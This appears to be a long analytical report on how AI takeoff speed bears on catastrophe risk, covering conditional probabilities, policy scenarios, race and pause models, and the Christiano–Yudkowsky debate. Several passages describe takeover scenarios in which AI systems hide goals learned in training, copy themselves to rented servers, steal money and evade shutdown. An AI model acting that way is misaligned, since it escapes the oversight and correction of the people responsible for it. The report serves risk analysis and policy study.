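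The chance that takeoff is slow and alignment succeeds depends on how often alignment succeeds in slow takeoffs, which may differ from how often it succeeds overall. If slow takeoff has an 80 percent chance, and alignment succeeds in 70 percent of slow takeoffs and 30 percent of fast ones, the chance of both is 0.7 × 80%, or 56 percent. Alignment succeeds in 62 percent of all futures, and multiplying that figure by 80 percent gives just under 50 percent, which is too low. Using the overall figure underestimates the joint probability whenever the two premises tend to be true together.

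### Learning that takeoff is slow and making it slow

Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 5 percent in a slow takeoff, 30 percent in a fast one, and 10 percent overall. A government that forced AI companies to go slowly would reduce the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent only if speed itself caused the whole difference between the slow and fast cases.

A slow takeoff might be a sign of something else that makes AI less dangerous. For example, AI research might turn out to be hard, so that every improvement takes a lot of work and people have time to understand each system before the next one arrives. Similarly, patients who leave hospital after one night usually recover better than patients who stay for a month, but this is mostly because they were less ill, so sending everyone home after one night wouldn't cure them.

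The earlier figures are consistent with this. In the table below, research is hard in 75 of the 100 futures. Takeoff is slow in all of these, and the chance of takeover is 4 percent. Research is easy in the other 25. Takeoff is still slow in 5 of them, with a 20 percent chance of takeover, and fast in the other 20, with a 30 percent chance.

| Kind of future | Number | Takeovers | Takeovers after a forced slowdown |
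|---|---|---|---|
| Hard research, slow takeoff | 75 | 3 | 3 |
| Easy research, slow takeoff anyway | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy research, fast takeoff | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 8 |

There are still 4 takeovers in the 80 slow futures, so the chance of takeover given a slow takeoff is 5 percent. But slowing down the fast futures doesn't make research hard, so at best it makes them like the 5 futures where research is easy and takeoff is slow anyway, where the chance of takeover is 20 percent. The overall risk then falls from 10 percent to 8 percent, so the government gets less than half of the improvement it expected.

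The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. P(takeover | slow) is the chance of takeover among futures where takeoff turns out to be slow, which is 5 percent here. P(takeover | do(slow)) is the chance of takeover if somebody makes takeoff slow, which is 8 percent. Someone who assumes a slow takeoff and rates the dangers usually estimates something like the first, and may never have thought about the second.

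The risk from a slow takeoff could also depend on how much competition remains. Takeoff might be slow because many companies share most of their ideas and nobody gets far ahead, which would also make it hard for one company or AI system to dominate the others. A deliberate slowdown, however, might reduce the number of competitors. In one scenario from *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), an international treaty allows only licensed companies to build the most advanced systems. Takeoff in that scenario is slower, but a few firms end up with most of the power.

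A deliberate slowdown might do more good than the conditional ratings suggest. It could come with inspections, better security and money for safety research, none of which would follow if takeoff were slow just because research is hard. So conditional ratings can't show how much slowing down would help without a separate argument about what people would do with the time.

### What conditional ratings are good for

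These mistakes are reasons to read conditional ratings carefully, but not to stop making them. "How likely is it that terrorists use AI to start a pandemic?" is a vague question because the answer depends on takeoff speed. Suppose one analyst puts the overall chance of catastrophic misuse at 6.8 percent and another puts it at 3.2 percent. They might argue at length about laboratory equipment when they could actually disagree only about the chance of a slow takeoff, which one puts at 80 percent and the other at 20 percent. Asking each analyst for two ratings, one assuming a slow takeoff and one assuming a fast takeoff, would quickly show this.

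Conditional ratings also let people work on the part they understand. A virologist may have a good idea of what a terrorist group could do with a capable AI model and two years to practise, but no opinion about how fast AI will improve. She can rate the danger for a slow takeoff, and someone else can estimate how likely a slow takeoff is. If that estimate changes, as Christiano's seems to have, her rating is still useful, because readers only have to change the weight they give it.

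A planner may have good reason to focus on slow takeoffs even if most of the danger lies in fast ones. In the example, a biosecurity programme that halved the chance of misuse in slow takeoffs would reduce the overall risk by 3.2 points. A programme that cut the chance of takeover by a tenth at both speeds would reduce it by only 1 point, although takeover is the larger danger. If nobody could do much in a three-week takeoff, it makes sense to spend the money where it helps. But this argument requires estimates of what each programme would achieve, and an author who relies on it should say so. Otherwise readers will assume that the dangers in the study are the biggest ones.

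### Scenario sets that cover several speeds

A report can include several scenarios with different takeoff speeds instead of assuming one speed. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most people at most of these tasks if it continues, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them if it takes off.

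| Progress by 2030 | Scenario | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | Automated persuasion and fake media undermine elections, and many young people depend on AI companions |
| Slows | Open Frontier | Criminals and states use freely available AI for constant cyberattacks, and some AI systems escape control |
| Continues | Augmented Growth | Workers lose skills, and dangerous systems may spread because safety standards are hard to enforce |
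| Continues | Transformation Economy | Many office workers lose their jobs, and people overrule AI less and less |
| Takes off | Take-Off | Deceptive AI controls critical systems during an arms race, and unemployment is very high |

Takeover is the main danger only in Take-Off, where AI systems have picked up goals in training and learned to hide them. Fixes seem to work, and incidents look isolated. But Open Frontier shows that loss of control doesn't require fast progress. Rogue systems there copy themselves in large numbers, gather resources and evade shutdown, even though AI still needs regular human help with its work.

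Slow Burn and Open Frontier both get the lowest score for AI capability, 1 out of 5, but Slow Burn gets 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. The main difference is who has the technology. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Assuming a slow takeoff therefore settles less about misuse risk than it seems to, because a single figure would still have to average over worlds as different as these.

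These categories describe how far AI has got by 2030, not takeoff speed as the rest of this report uses the term. In Slow Burn, takeoff hasn't really started by then. The Government Office for Science warns that slower progress might leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough later. Slow Burn could therefore end in a fast takeoff in 2036, so treating it as evidence about slow takeoffs confuses when takeoff happens with how fast it is.

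In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, arranged by how fast AI improves and how few organisations develop the best systems. In The Plateau, a shortage of good training data holds progress back, leading either to a fairly pleasant lull or to a wave of automated hacking after a group removes the safeguards from a free model. In Big AI, three American companies control about 85 percent of the market, and the dangers are unemployment and companies that can threaten to withdraw their services from governments. Arms Race leads either to a war over Taiwan, in which machines make most of the decisions, or to an uneasy balance between rival blocs.

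Diplomacy, the scenario with the licensing treaty, depends on a warning shot. An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before anybody stops it. The incident frightens governments into cooperating, though in one ending their cooperation breaks down. The remaining scenario is a rapid takeoff driven by AI that improves itself. The Centre defines a sudden takeoff as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, and considers it important mostly because it makes misalignment more likely.

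The two organisations disagree on at least one point about what would happen in a slow takeoff. The Centre discarded scenarios in which the United States and China have an AI arms race without AI that can greatly speed up AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't care enough about weaker AI. Open Frontier, however, combines slow progress with escalating cyberwarfare and a conflict in East Asia that cuts off the chip supply. If the Centre is right, Martin's emphasis on war in a slow takeoff would look much weaker. But the Centre's argument is doubtful, because governments could start an arms race over what they expect AI to do later.

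The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its report, and Özcan and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios. One British scenario in five is a takeoff, but this doesn't mean that a takeoff has a 20 percent chance. In the original British exercise in 2023, 32 combinations of outcomes were cut to 13, and experts voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also gives diversity as a reason for its choice. The Centre left out futures with powerful free models and no large-scale misuse, although it didn't consider them unlikely, because futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers.

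Assigning a probability to each British scenario isn't enough to apply the law of total probability, because the scenarios aren't mutually exclusive. The real future could combine several of them or move from one to another. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government so that officials can use them to test policies. A minister who thinks her department will respond sensibly has to adjust for that response.

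A set of scenarios is most useful when the same conclusion holds in every scenario, because then their probabilities don't matter. The Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* claims that large changes lie ahead whatever one assumes about AI's abilities. RAND applies similar reasoning to strategy. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, it recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, for instance on emergency plans and ways to verify international agreements, because so much about the coming takeoff is unknown.

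Some policies help in one scenario and do harm in another. Barak points out that fear of misuse or loss of control is a reason to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, while fear that a few people will seize power is a reason to spread it widely. A government can compromise, but it can't do both fully, so it needs at least rough probabilities to decide which danger deserves more weight.

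### Whether an intelligence explosion is the wrong thing to discuss

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), the economist Noah Smith questions whether the speed of takeoff deserves so much attention. He says nearly every discussion of AI safety he encounters is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. After summarising the evidence on both sides, he writes that he has grown "increasingly skeptical that this is the right discussion we should be having".

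Conditional ratings can test whether takeoff speed affects a risk. Speed makes no difference if the risk is equally likely in every case. If misuse had an 8 percent chance in both slow and fast takeoffs, its overall chance would be 8 percent no matter which takeoff people expected, and anyone worried about misuse would gain nothing by arguing about takeoff speed.

Some real dangers come close to this, such as Martin's accidental nuclear war and AI-assisted bioweapons, which could both arrive before takeoff starts. The Government Office for Science finds that cyberattacks, scientific misuse and loss of control could all cause serious harm without dramatic improvements in AI. Smith is right that people are having the wrong discussion if they put off dealing with these dangers until they know whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

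His objection is much weaker for takeover, because speed affects how much time people have to correct their mistakes. In Diplomacy, Nova escapes in late 2027. Governments hold an emergency summit in early 2028, researchers announce a reliable way to prevent AI systems from scheming in about 2030, and countries sign the treaty in late 2031. Even in this story, where things go well, the treaty comes four years after the warning shot. If AI had gone from Nova to superintelligence in four months, none of this would have been ready. In the invented example, more than half of the takeover risk came from the fifth of futures in which takeoff was fast.

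Smith's objection is more convincing as an objection to treating several questions as one. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that the usual claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of the world each combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. People who accept the direction but doubt the speed would still have to worry about machines taking over most of the work and most of the decisions over decades.

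The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doesn't think an intelligence explosion is close, and he expects that even AI that can do every well-defined research task would still depend on people for the work between those tasks. He considers this dependence good for safety because it gives people many chances to check what AI is doing. But he thinks people could lose that control under "full" recursive self-improvement, where AI builds its successors in a closed loop. He calls the closed loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power.

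This counts against dropping self-improvement from the discussion, since even a sceptic about an intelligence explosion thinks the closed loop matters. It also supports part of what Smith says. AI could build its successors for ten years without an explosion, and people would still have given up most of their chances to notice a problem. Regulators don't need to settle how fast takeoff will be before asking a company whether people still check each step.

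## Whether a slower takeoff lowers the total risk

Most people who compare the two think a slow takeoff would be safer than a fast one. They expect early AI systems to cause some frightening but survivable accidents that people will learn from. They also expect researchers to test safety methods on weak systems before strong ones exist, and governments to have time to adapt. These expectations are plausible but not guaranteed. A slow takeoff also adds risks of its own, because more companies and countries can join the race and everybody lives with dangerous technology for longer.

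### Warning shots

A slow takeoff leaves room for warning shots because AI can do damage for a period before it can take over. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people who dismiss an international agreement on superintelligence assume the dangers will stay abstract and controversial, but that if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible.

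Some incidents that might count as warning shots have already happened. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes the reaction in 2026 to one that raised doubts about how OpenAI secures its testing environments. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the incident "unprecedented and alarming" and told the company to preserve its data. The essay calls it unnerving that there had been many similar moments in the previous nine months.

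An incident only works as a warning if people agree on what it means. When an AI agent gets out of a test environment, one engineer might see an early escape attempt and another a routine bug. People can always interpret a warning shot as a bug, because it does no terrible harm. A slow takeoff gives more chances for an incident too serious to dismiss this way, but it might not produce one.

People might also fail to learn from a clear warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the response to AI warning signs so far looks more like "no response" than a bad one. It says even a large shock might lead to a response like the one to COVID, which most people think went badly.

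The assumption of "no response" is now too strong. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports that over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support work on ways to control the pace of AI development. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents because voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Both are only requests, however. A frightened government usually adopts whatever policy is ready, so a warning shot probably helps most if somebody has already drafted a good law. A warning shot could also backfire, for example if a government sees how powerful a rival's AI is and decides to build its own faster.

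### Testing on weaker systems

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in 2014 that safety research may turn out to be useless because researchers don't know what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have a period when they knew much better what they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also grow, and researchers would do perhaps hundreds of times as much work in that period as in all the years before.

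AI could do some of that work. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers make the next one safe, as GPT-5 might help with GPT-6. The plan assumes that checking safety research is much easier than doing it, and that an AI can help with the research before it is capable enough to be dangerous. Small steps between generations make the plan more likely to work. It could still fail if one generation passes a hidden fault on to the next, or if people eventually can't judge the research the AI produces.

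Small steps can also add up to a large risk. Suppose a company releases 20 models during a takeoff, and each has an independent 3 percent chance of permanently escaping control. No single release looks reckless, but the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 percent. One big step might also get more scrutiny than twenty small ones. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it wouldn't. When each model is only slightly better than last month's, there is no similarly obvious time to check for danger, and each safe release makes the next check feel less necessary.

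As in Christiano's takeover stories, repairs remove only the faults that people notice, so experience with weak systems is poor evidence about hidden faults. That experience is still useful, because an engineer is more likely to spot something odd in a new model that differs only a little from one she understands than in a model ten generations later.

### Institutions and rivals

A three-year takeoff counts as slow, but it would still give parliaments little time to act. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, and AI changed a great deal in the meantime. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Institutions could adapt during a ten-year takeoff, but in one lasting two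 or three years they would mostly have to use laws and agencies that already existed.

Extra time also helps competitors catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord see some advantages in this, since a world with many AI systems might keep roughly the present balance of power and wouldn't depend on a single system behaving well. But competitors also push each other to hurry. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. When they race, takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 percent.

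Gan assumed the racing figures and used the model to calculate the figures for the common rule. Neither set should be read as a forecast, but the reasons for the gap between them are fairly general. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down less than it does. Adding companies makes each one race harder, and total risk rises in the cases Gan calculates. A slow takeoff caused by an agreement between three companies is therefore quite different from one that gives ten more companies time to reach the frontier. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise conclude that the danger depends on market structure and resources as well as on the technology.

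Audits alone don't remove the incentive to race. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their pace of development. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't change the speed of the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that has some room to pause AI development alone, and a joint pause that gets harder to enforce over time. A country six months behind gets about 81 percent of its early progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader pauses, the follower has fewer and fewer ideas left to pick up, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A pause by both countries would protect both, but chips would keep getting more plentiful during it. After two years, a follower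 that secretly broke the agreement could catch up in under six months. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months.

### A longer period of exposure

Dangerous tools spread during a slow takeoff, as in Martin's story about terrorists who get hold of AI-designed weapons. A slow takeoff also exposes people for longer to dangers unrelated to AI, such as asteroids and nuclear war.

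Dangers unrelated to AI are a weak reason to hurry. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut the risk from AI by about 1 percent and add only 0.0001 percent of natural risk. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, or roughly 0.001 percent a year. On these numbers, a year's delay would lower the total risk even if it cut the risk from AI by only a tenth as much as estimated.

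The case for a slower takeoff is weaker if the world already has a dangerous technology that the next one would protect against. For example, if AI can design a pandemic pathogen in 2031 but can't help produce a vaccine quickly enough until 2034, a faster takeoff might shorten that three-year gap. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress reduces the time spent at each level of technology and makes societies richer, so they can spend more on safety. In a 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

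Their argument is about technology in general, and it is a good reply to anyone who assumes that staying at the current level of technology is safe. It supports a faster takeoff only if the danger comes mostly from the time spent at each level. If each new level is more dangerous than the last, or if the main danger comes from reaching it, moving faster doesn't reduce the total risk much.

### Hurrying now to go slowly later

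Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that many people there thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". The post on short timelines tries to make the strongest case for this view, though its authors don't fully accept it. They grant that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be safer still, but they argue that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer people wait, partly because coordination gets harder and partly because of a "compute overhang".

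A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that AI developers could suddenly put to use. Suppose a company discovers how to run a human-level AI researcher on 100 chips. If it owns 1,000 chips, it can run only ten researchers until it gets more chips. If it makes the discovery ten years later, when it owns ten million chips, it can run 100,000 immediately. A ban on large training runs could also create an overhang if chip production continued in the meantime.

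The argument that a slower takeoff lowers the total risk also depends on time during takeoff being more useful than time before it. There are good reasons to think it is. Safety researchers could experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, legislators usually respond to technology that already exists, and the public would get used to AI by living with it.

One reader of the post guessed that a six-month pause now would lose about three months during takeoff, because chips would keep improving during the pause and progress would be faster afterwards. If so, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty. Nobody has measured how much time a pause would lose later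 or how much more valuable that time would be.

The main objection to building AGI sooner in the hope of a slower takeoff is that companies can't choose the speed of takeoff, which depends largely on the technology. If takeoff turns out to be fast anyway, they will have given up years of preparation for nothing. A defender of the strategy replied by imagining two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so the chance of survival is 1 percent, or zero if companies hurry. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and hurrying raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. Averaged over both worlds, hurrying raises the chance of survival from 3 to 25 percent.

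This result comes almost entirely from the 45-point gain in the second world. If hurrying gained 5 points there and lost 10 in the first, it would be a mistake. The example shows that the strategy could be right even if a slow takeoff isn't guaranteed, but it isn't evidence that the real gain is anywhere near 45 points.

Some of the case is also weaker now. It relied on the frontier companies all being Western, but the AI Futures Project now puts the leading country's advantage over its closest rival at only four to eight months. A company worried about an overhang should also be reluctant to expand the world's chip supply, yet by early 2024 Altman was trying to do so. The strategy is also what a leading AI company would want to do anyway, which doesn't make it wrong but does give outsiders reason to check the numbers carefully.

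Bostrom (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks and months after the actual system exists, because researchers can then study it and use it in their work, and to slow after that. In his models, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

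Bostrom's case for hurrying rests largely on his choice to count only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die within decades without superintelligence. On his simplest assumptions, launching it would raise their average life expectancy even if it had a 96 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept his claims about safety research without agreeing that we should hurry.

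Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and convince people that pausing is pointless, push research into military or secret programmes, or leave an overhang that causes a jump when the pause ends. These objections apply to particular pauses, and most would be weaker against a short, well-enforced pause that begins when dangerous systems are close.

### Hazard per month and hazard per step

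Whether a longer takeoff is more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger per month of keeping a model of a given ability in use. Step hazard is the danger per unit of ability gained, from building a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows.

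If F is the AI's ability, the hazard at any moment is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h is state hazard, k is step hazard, speed is the ability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves both hazards. At half the speed, the same gain in ability takes twice as many months. The total state hazard therefore doubles, but the total step hazard doesn't change, because the step hazard per month halves.

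Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe is then:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe P of about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

Gan assumes that a full-speed takeoff, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project, which gave them as an example and said it was highly uncertain. Solving 1 − e^(−H) = 0.75 gives a cumulative hazard H of ln 4, or about 1.386.

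Now suppose takeoff lasts 36 months instead, and AI spends twice as long at every level of ability. The table below keeps everything else as simple as possible.

| Takeoff | What happens to the hazard | H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Starting case | 1.386 | 75% |
| 36 months | All of it is per month, so H doubles | 2.773 | 94% |
| 36 months | Half is per month and half per step, so H rises by half | 2.079 | 87.5% |
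| 36 months | All of it is per step, so H is unchanged | 1.386 | 75% |
| 36 months | Added safety knowledge halves the original H | 0.693 | 50% |

In this calculation, slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. To reach 50 percent, the extra knowledge has to cut the hazard by half if the hazard is all per step, by two thirds if it is split evenly between per step and per month, and by three quarters if it is all per month.

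### When delay helps

Gan's own model splits the hazard evenly between the two kinds at full speed and puts three quarters of it in the last three months, when AI is most capable. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month.

Gan got the 8.3 percent by working backwards from another AI Futures Project judgement, that good regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. He represents the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. A year of safety research multiplies the later hazard by 0.356, which reduces H from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model isn't very dangerous. The total of 0.511 gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's model therefore doesn't show that a year's pause would have this effect, because he assumed it.

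The model is more useful for working out when a pause is worthwhile. If a month of safety research removes a fraction m of the later hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard by about:

m × A − w

At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 per month. It falls over time because there is less hazard left to prevent and the existing model becomes more dangerous. After about month 16, pausing raises the risk.

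The AI Futures Project says nearly the opposite, that slowing down is most valuable late, because going too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Gan tests a version of this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and that half of what people learn early becomes useless for later models. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves to about month nine. This lowers the chance of catastrophe modestly, to 27 percent from 30 percent for a pause at the start. When he changes only one of these assumptions, starting immediately is still the best choice or very nearly the best.

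Both could be right about different kinds of delay. In Gan's model, a late pause is risky if a dangerous AI system is still running, but the AI Futures Project wants companies to be able to withdraw a system that they catch misbehaving. Withdrawing it would remove much of the risk of pausing late.

Some of Gan's results hold even if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a limit on research computing that stretches takeoff from 18 to 30 months raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models. Making companies do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late. But a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because chips keep accumulating during the pause and the company later moves through the most dangerous levels faster. Gan notes that the pause could instead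 raise the risk if going twice as fast makes each step more dangerous, as people who worry about an overhang expect.

He mainly asks whether a government can promise both a low monthly risk and a short delay. He limits the risk to about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and the delay to 12 months in case a rival country catches up. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is 57 times the combined risk limit, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the total is about 17 months. Takeoff can last at most 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, the halvings take too long and no policy can meet both limits.

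Under one policy, the company does only safety research for a year, then develops AI at the original pace while putting all its spare computing power into safety. The policy works if it is at least 69 percent as productive. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers get no service until takeoff ends.

These percentages depend heavily on the starting judgements. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The model also counts only loss of control during takeoff, so it leaves out misuse and war, which could get worse the longer takeoff lasts. In the model, delay reduces takeover risk if safety research is productive and the delay comes before existing models become too dangerous. Whether delay reduces total risk also depends on how fast the other dangers grow.

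### Where extra effort counts most

Someone who thinks a slow takeoff is both safer and more likely might still do more good by preparing for a fast one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that far less safety work would get done in a fast takeoff, so each extra piece of work would make a bigger difference.

Suppose 100 researchers work on safety before a fast takeoff and 10,000 do so by the end of a slow one, and each 1 percent increase in effort does the same amount of good in both cases. One more researcher adds 1 percent to the effort in the fast case and 0.01 percent in the slow one. Even if a fast takeoff has only a 10 percent chance, preparing for it is about eleven times as valuable as preparing for a slow one (0.1 × 1 compared with 0.9 × 0.01).

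The advantage disappears if a fast takeoff is hopeless, because an extra researcher would then achieve nothing. It also shrinks if early work helps later researchers. Some research takes years no matter how many people work on it, and a good idea in 2026 could save thousands of people from a dead end in 2030.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that technical researchers can reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing what to work on, but people choosing an overall strategy shouldn't, because their decisions may affect how fast takeoff is. For example, AI modelled closely on the brain might be harder to understand, which would be bad in a fast takeoff, but it might also be harder for such an AI to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would count only the first effect. However, as the earlier discussion of forced slowdowns showed, deliberately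 slowing takeoff may bring only part of the safety found in takeoffs that are slow anyway.

Takeoff speed also affects who does the safety work. In a fast takeoff, AI systems don't cause much obvious trouble beforehand, so people who already worry about catastrophe do most of the work. In a slow one, companies run into versions of the same problems in ordinary products and pay people to fix them. In that case, the people most worried about extinction should look for the problems that companies will neglect.

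Industry practice in 2026 fits the slow case fairly well. Companies routinely train their models on human judgements of good and bad answers, a method that alignment researchers helped develop, and they use AI systems to evaluate other AI systems. They do this partly because customers want products that follow instructions. But some of the people involved, such as Anthropic's founders, were already worried about catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's research doesn't show what an unworried industry would have done. The same practices could also precede a fast takeoff that starts next year.

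Companies have the least commercial incentive to fix faults that customers can't see and to do research that is useful only for much stronger systems. The AI Futures Project warns that even its preferred regulation, a limit on each company's monthly risk, might not encourage enough long-term alignment research. Companies also have little reason to develop ways for rival countries to check each other's data centres. Ord suggests physical inspections, matched reductions in computing power, and chips that report their location. In Gan's model of two countries, cheaper monitoring is one of the few things that make a pause last longer.

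## The arguments for a slow takeoff

People who expect a slow takeoff mostly give one of four reasons. They think that weaker AI will transform the world before stronger AI exists, that the need for experiments and chips limits what extra intelligence can achieve, that good research judgement is hard to train into an AI, or that people take decades to adopt new technology. Some of these arguments support different conclusions. A shortage of chips would slow the growth of AI's abilities, while gradual adoption would slow only its effects on the economy and society.

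### Weaker AI comes first

The best-known argument comes from the 2018 essay in which Christiano set out the gradual view. It has three premises:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build.
2. The slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful, both for making money and for fighting wars.
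3. People compete for money and power, so they will build the slightly worse AI as soon as they can and put it to use.

Christiano concludes that AI will transform the world before anyone builds extremely capable AI. He argues that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that merely transformed the world, and collect the profits in between. He thinks most of the history of technology fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

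Smooth progress can still be fast, so the argument counts against sudden jumps but not against a short takeoff.

Our own species is the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but nothing close to our technology. If AI develops in the same way, companies will have chimp-like systems that are worth very little, and soon afterwards a system that can outperform everyone. Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution selected chimps for having offspring, not for doing science, and a trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so their system at the chimp stage would be nothing like a chimp. He thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

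Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution didn't select for engineering ability, but draws the opposite lesson. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can build nuclear power stations. They evolved from something like a chimp's brain through changes to fairly few genes. He concludes that a small change in design can make a mind vastly more general, and that AI developers might come across such a change too.

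He argues that the difference between evolution and AI companies is a reason to expect a different curve, but not a reason to expect a smooth one. For the economy to double over four years first, some AI must be general enough to transform most industries but not general enough to lead to a far better AI during those four years. Christiano doesn't show that such an AI must exist.

Yudkowsky also disputes the idea that a slightly worse version of a technology is nearly as useful. No earlier cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was already close to doing so, but any reaction still died out. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. He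 thinks self-improving AI could behave like this, with a tiny improvement in design turning a process that dies out into one that explodes.

Christiano argues that if AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, it will be about equal to the human contribution when it overtakes it, and will still be growing at a speed people can measure. He guessed that AI would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. He also expects big jumps mainly in areas that have received little investment, such as Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. By the time AGI is close, he expects the industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research and to have few easy gains left.

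A smooth process can still finish quickly, as his own example shows. He imagines AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year. He also says a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or can't, and then one day start.

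AI coding tools have so far developed much as Christiano predicted. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and eventually a large increase in the speed of programming. In 2021 he described OpenAI's Codex as still not useful, and it took several years of steady improvement before such systems could do much of a programmer's work. This is some evidence for his view, but it is also consistent with Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky expects the sudden step to come later.

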